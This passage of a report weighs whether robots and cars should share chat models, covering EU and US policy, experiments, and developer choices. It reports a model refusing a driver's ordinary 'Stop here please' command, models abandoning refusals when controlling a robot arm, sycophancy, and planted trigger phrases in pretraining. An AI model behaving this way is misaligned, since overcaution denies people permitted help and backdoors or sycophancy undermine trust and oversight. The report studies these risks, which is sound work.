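An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

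Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles. Whether the duties apply to a robot depends on its use and on which product law covers it.

The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A consumer model remains covered if an army adopts a copy, but a version that only the army uses is exempt.

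### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated armed vehicles. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that the people who use these weapons must follow the law of war and the weapons' safety rules.

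The directive also requires new tests when a weapon changes, including a software regression test to confirm that its safety features still work. This requirement would be hard to meet if the weapon used a chat provider's live model, because the provider could change the model at any time.

The 2023 text was due for replacement in 2026. On June 5, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the department has published a new version.

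NSPM-11 supports arguments both for and against shared models. It instructs agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI where appropriate, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, which favors models related to consumer products. But contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval (Small Wars Journal, 2026). If a vendor updated its public chatbot and the military's copy together, a bad update could accidentally violate that condition.

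The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A supplier might therefore be unable to apply its consumer usage rules to a military edition, even if both the consumer and military editions have the same weights.

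The directive's definitions matter for chat models that help choose targets. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. Under that definition, a chat model that recommends targets could need the same kind of testing as drone guidance software.

### The case for sharing

Broad knowledge is the best reason to share a model. Road recordings may include no burning cars, while training data from much of the internet probably includes many. Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments support this, since models without pretraining mostly did far worse. But separate models built on a shared base get the same pretraining, and nothing in those experiments suggests that a controller benefits from a chatbot's persona. A planner that has to understand vague requests may gain more from chat training.

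Sharing a model also saves money, because one expensive pretraining run can serve many products. Sharing only the base model keeps most of that saving. Using the chat model for control as well avoids the cost of separate post-training, but the cost of retesting after frequent chat updates can cancel that extra saving.

A single robot arm like the one in the earlier calculation would need about 54 days to test one new version for a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 failure rate. If the control model changes every month along with the chatbot, the company needs nearly two arms running all year, which a robot maker could afford. But showing each month that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 23 arms.

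Supporters of sharing can also argue that a popular chatbot gets far more testing than any robot, since millions of people try unusual requests on it. This helps find general flaws in language and vision, but it is a poor substitute for testing control. In Alt's experiment, models gave up their refusals about twice as often when they controlled a simulated arm as in chat, so chat tests alone would have understated the problem. User approval can also mislead, since people in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

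With a shared model, the company can fix a fault in one place. This helps with flaws from pretraining, such as a planted trigger phrase, which separate teams might otherwise each have to find. However, products receive the fix immediately only if they run on a shared service, and new errors then spread just as fast. A general fix may also fail when the model controls a machine, as the context-confusion experiments suggest.

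### The case for separation

Control over post-training is the best reason to keep the models separate. Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, point out that carmakers have almost no influence over how AI companies train general-purpose models. They tested four such models with Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns a driver's spoken requests into commands for the car. A person spoke 30 commands to each model in a bench test, without a moving car.

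When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, while the other three models chose the stop command. Chat post-training commonly teaches models to refuse some requests, but here obeying was probably the safe choice. The reply shows that a habit suited to chat can appear when a model handles vehicle commands. It was a single reply from an old model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is today, and the refusal had nothing to do with humor or engagement. A carmaker that does its own post-training could add examples of stopping on request, while one that licenses a finished model may have only instructions and outside checks.

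The table shows the delay from speech to command in the same test, and how far a car at 30 metres per second would travel in that time. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the average covers only the language model's part of the delay.

| Model | Average delay | Distance | Longest delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 55 m | 4.6 s | 138 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 93 m | 4.5 s | 136 m |
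| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 110 m | 5.2 s | 157 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s | 525 m | 105.1 s | 3,152 m |

Most of these delays would be tolerable for a change of route, but not for steering. All four models are now out of date, and newer ones may respond faster. Still, a small control model has an obvious speed advantage, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it need not perform worse. Speed is therefore a strong reason to use a separate model for motion control, but a weak one for a planner that only sets goals. The small model also doesn't have to be developed entirely separately, since a company can distill it from a large one.

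Using a separate control model makes version control easier because the model changes only when its own team changes it. This avoids substitutions like the one that replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash. But a company can get most of this benefit with a shared model if it stores the weights itself or has a contract that guarantees a fixed version.

Separate models can also make responsibility clearer, because one team chooses the control model's post-training data, rewards and tests. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers have traditionally expected to follow a machine-learning component from data collection through testing, which is difficult with a licensed chat model. No study cited here measures whether clearer responsibility reduces accidents, though. If both teams start from one base model, the control team still depends on the pretraining team for information about that model's data.

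Separate post-training also doesn't make two models' errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this with closely related Llama models. A company that wants an independent monitor needs a different source of information, such as a distance sensor, more than a second version of the same base model.

### What developers have done, and their reasons

Google shares Gemini's knowledge with robots but trains specialized models to control them. In announcing Gemini Robotics in March 2025, Google said the model used Gemini's understanding of the world to handle situations missing from its training. Google also reported that Gemini Robotics generalized much better than other vision-language-action models. Those models differed from it in more than their base model, so the comparison can't show how much Gemini contributed. Google's use of smaller models on the robot itself fits the view that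 planners benefit from broad knowledge while controllers need speed.

Figure, a robot maker, seemed to choose full separation. It had used OpenAI's models for speech and visual reasoning, but its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced the end of the partnership in February 2025. He argued that a company has to build its own robot AI to make it work at scale, for the same reason that it can't outsource its hardware. About two weeks later, Figure presented Helix, a system that ran entirely on the robot. A network of 80 million parameters sent commands to the upper body 200 times per second, and a slower model of 7 billion parameters interpreted scenes and language.

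But the slower model in Helix started from an open vision-language model that Figure had not pretrained. Figure gained control over robot training, timing and versions without building everything from scratch. It did not name the starting model, so outsiders can't tell whether it had already received chat post-training. A company's claim that it built a robot model in-house is therefore weak evidence that the model has no connection to a chatbot.

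Anthropic separated its models for a different reason. It said it built Claude Gov from government customers' feedback, for work such as strategic planning and intelligence analysis. The models were meant to refuse less often when handling classified material and to better understand intelligence documents and important foreign languages. Separate post-training can make such changes to what a model knows and refuses without a new base model. Anthropic also said the models went through the same safety testing as its others. The announcement concerned work with text and data, not control of weapons.

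The company kept less separation between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This lets Anthropic serve groups with different needs and risks without training a second model.

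Different safeguards can work well when certain kinds of request are dangerous. They are less suited to a robot, because what is in the room can make an ordinary request dangerous. Both products would also have any traits in the shared weights. The Fable and Mythos release is therefore a useful example of separate access to one model, but it is not evidence that safeguards can prevent a chat persona from affecting a machine's decisions.

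These developers said they separated models for reasons of performance, speed, access and customers' needs. None appears to have cited carry-over from a consumer persona. Current practice is therefore weak evidence about whether a persona is dangerous, though it is good evidence about what companies find useful.

### Which degree of sharing suits which use

An in-car assistant that only talks, plays music or changes the temperature can reasonably use the public chat service. The carmaker mainly has to limit distraction and make sure the assistant can't access the driving functions. If the assistant can tell the car when to turn or how fast to go, it needs the same safety evidence as a motion planner.

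For a robot planner, a shared base with separate post-training seems the best default. It retains most of the useful knowledge, keeps a consumer persona from carrying over directly, and lets the control team decide when the model changes. A retrained chat model could make sense if the robot has to converse well, but the company should compare it with a copy that received plain post-training.

Direct motion control benefits least from a chatbot and has the tightest limits on response time. A small model running on the machine is a better choice, whether it starts from a shared base model or shares only methods. The small model still needs a verified safe controller that can take over.

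Nobody appears to have measured all four arrangements on the same machine, so the ratings below are judgments. "Hazard tests" are tests of the machine's actions under conditions that include jokes, dares and pressure from users.

| Degree of sharing | Carry-over | Common errors | Cost | Evidence for an in-car assistant | Evidence for a robot planner | Evidence for a motion controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
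| Shared service | Highest, with only instructions and outside checks to limit it | Nearly all | Cheapest to build, but needs frequent retesting | Distraction tests, and proof that it can't reach driving functions | Hazard tests after every chat update, and permission checks on commands | Usually unsuitable because of delay and unplanned changes |
| Retrained chat model | Unknown, depending on what survives retraining | Many | Low to moderate | The same tests for each version | Hazard tests, and comparison with a plainly trained copy | The same comparison on hardware, timing tests and a verified safe controller |
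| Shared base | No direct route, but possible through data that the chatbot wrote | Many, especially from pretraining | Moderate, because of separate post-training | The same tests, though the extra cost is rarely worthwhile | Hazard tests, and a check of where the training data came from | Hazard and timing tests on hardware, and a verified safe controller |
| Shared methods | Low, unless the models share data or rewards | Probably fewer, but not zero | High for a large planner, possibly low for a small controller | The same tests, though the extra cost is rarely worthwhile | Hazard tests, and tests of general knowledge | Hazard and timing tests on hardware, and a verified safe controller |
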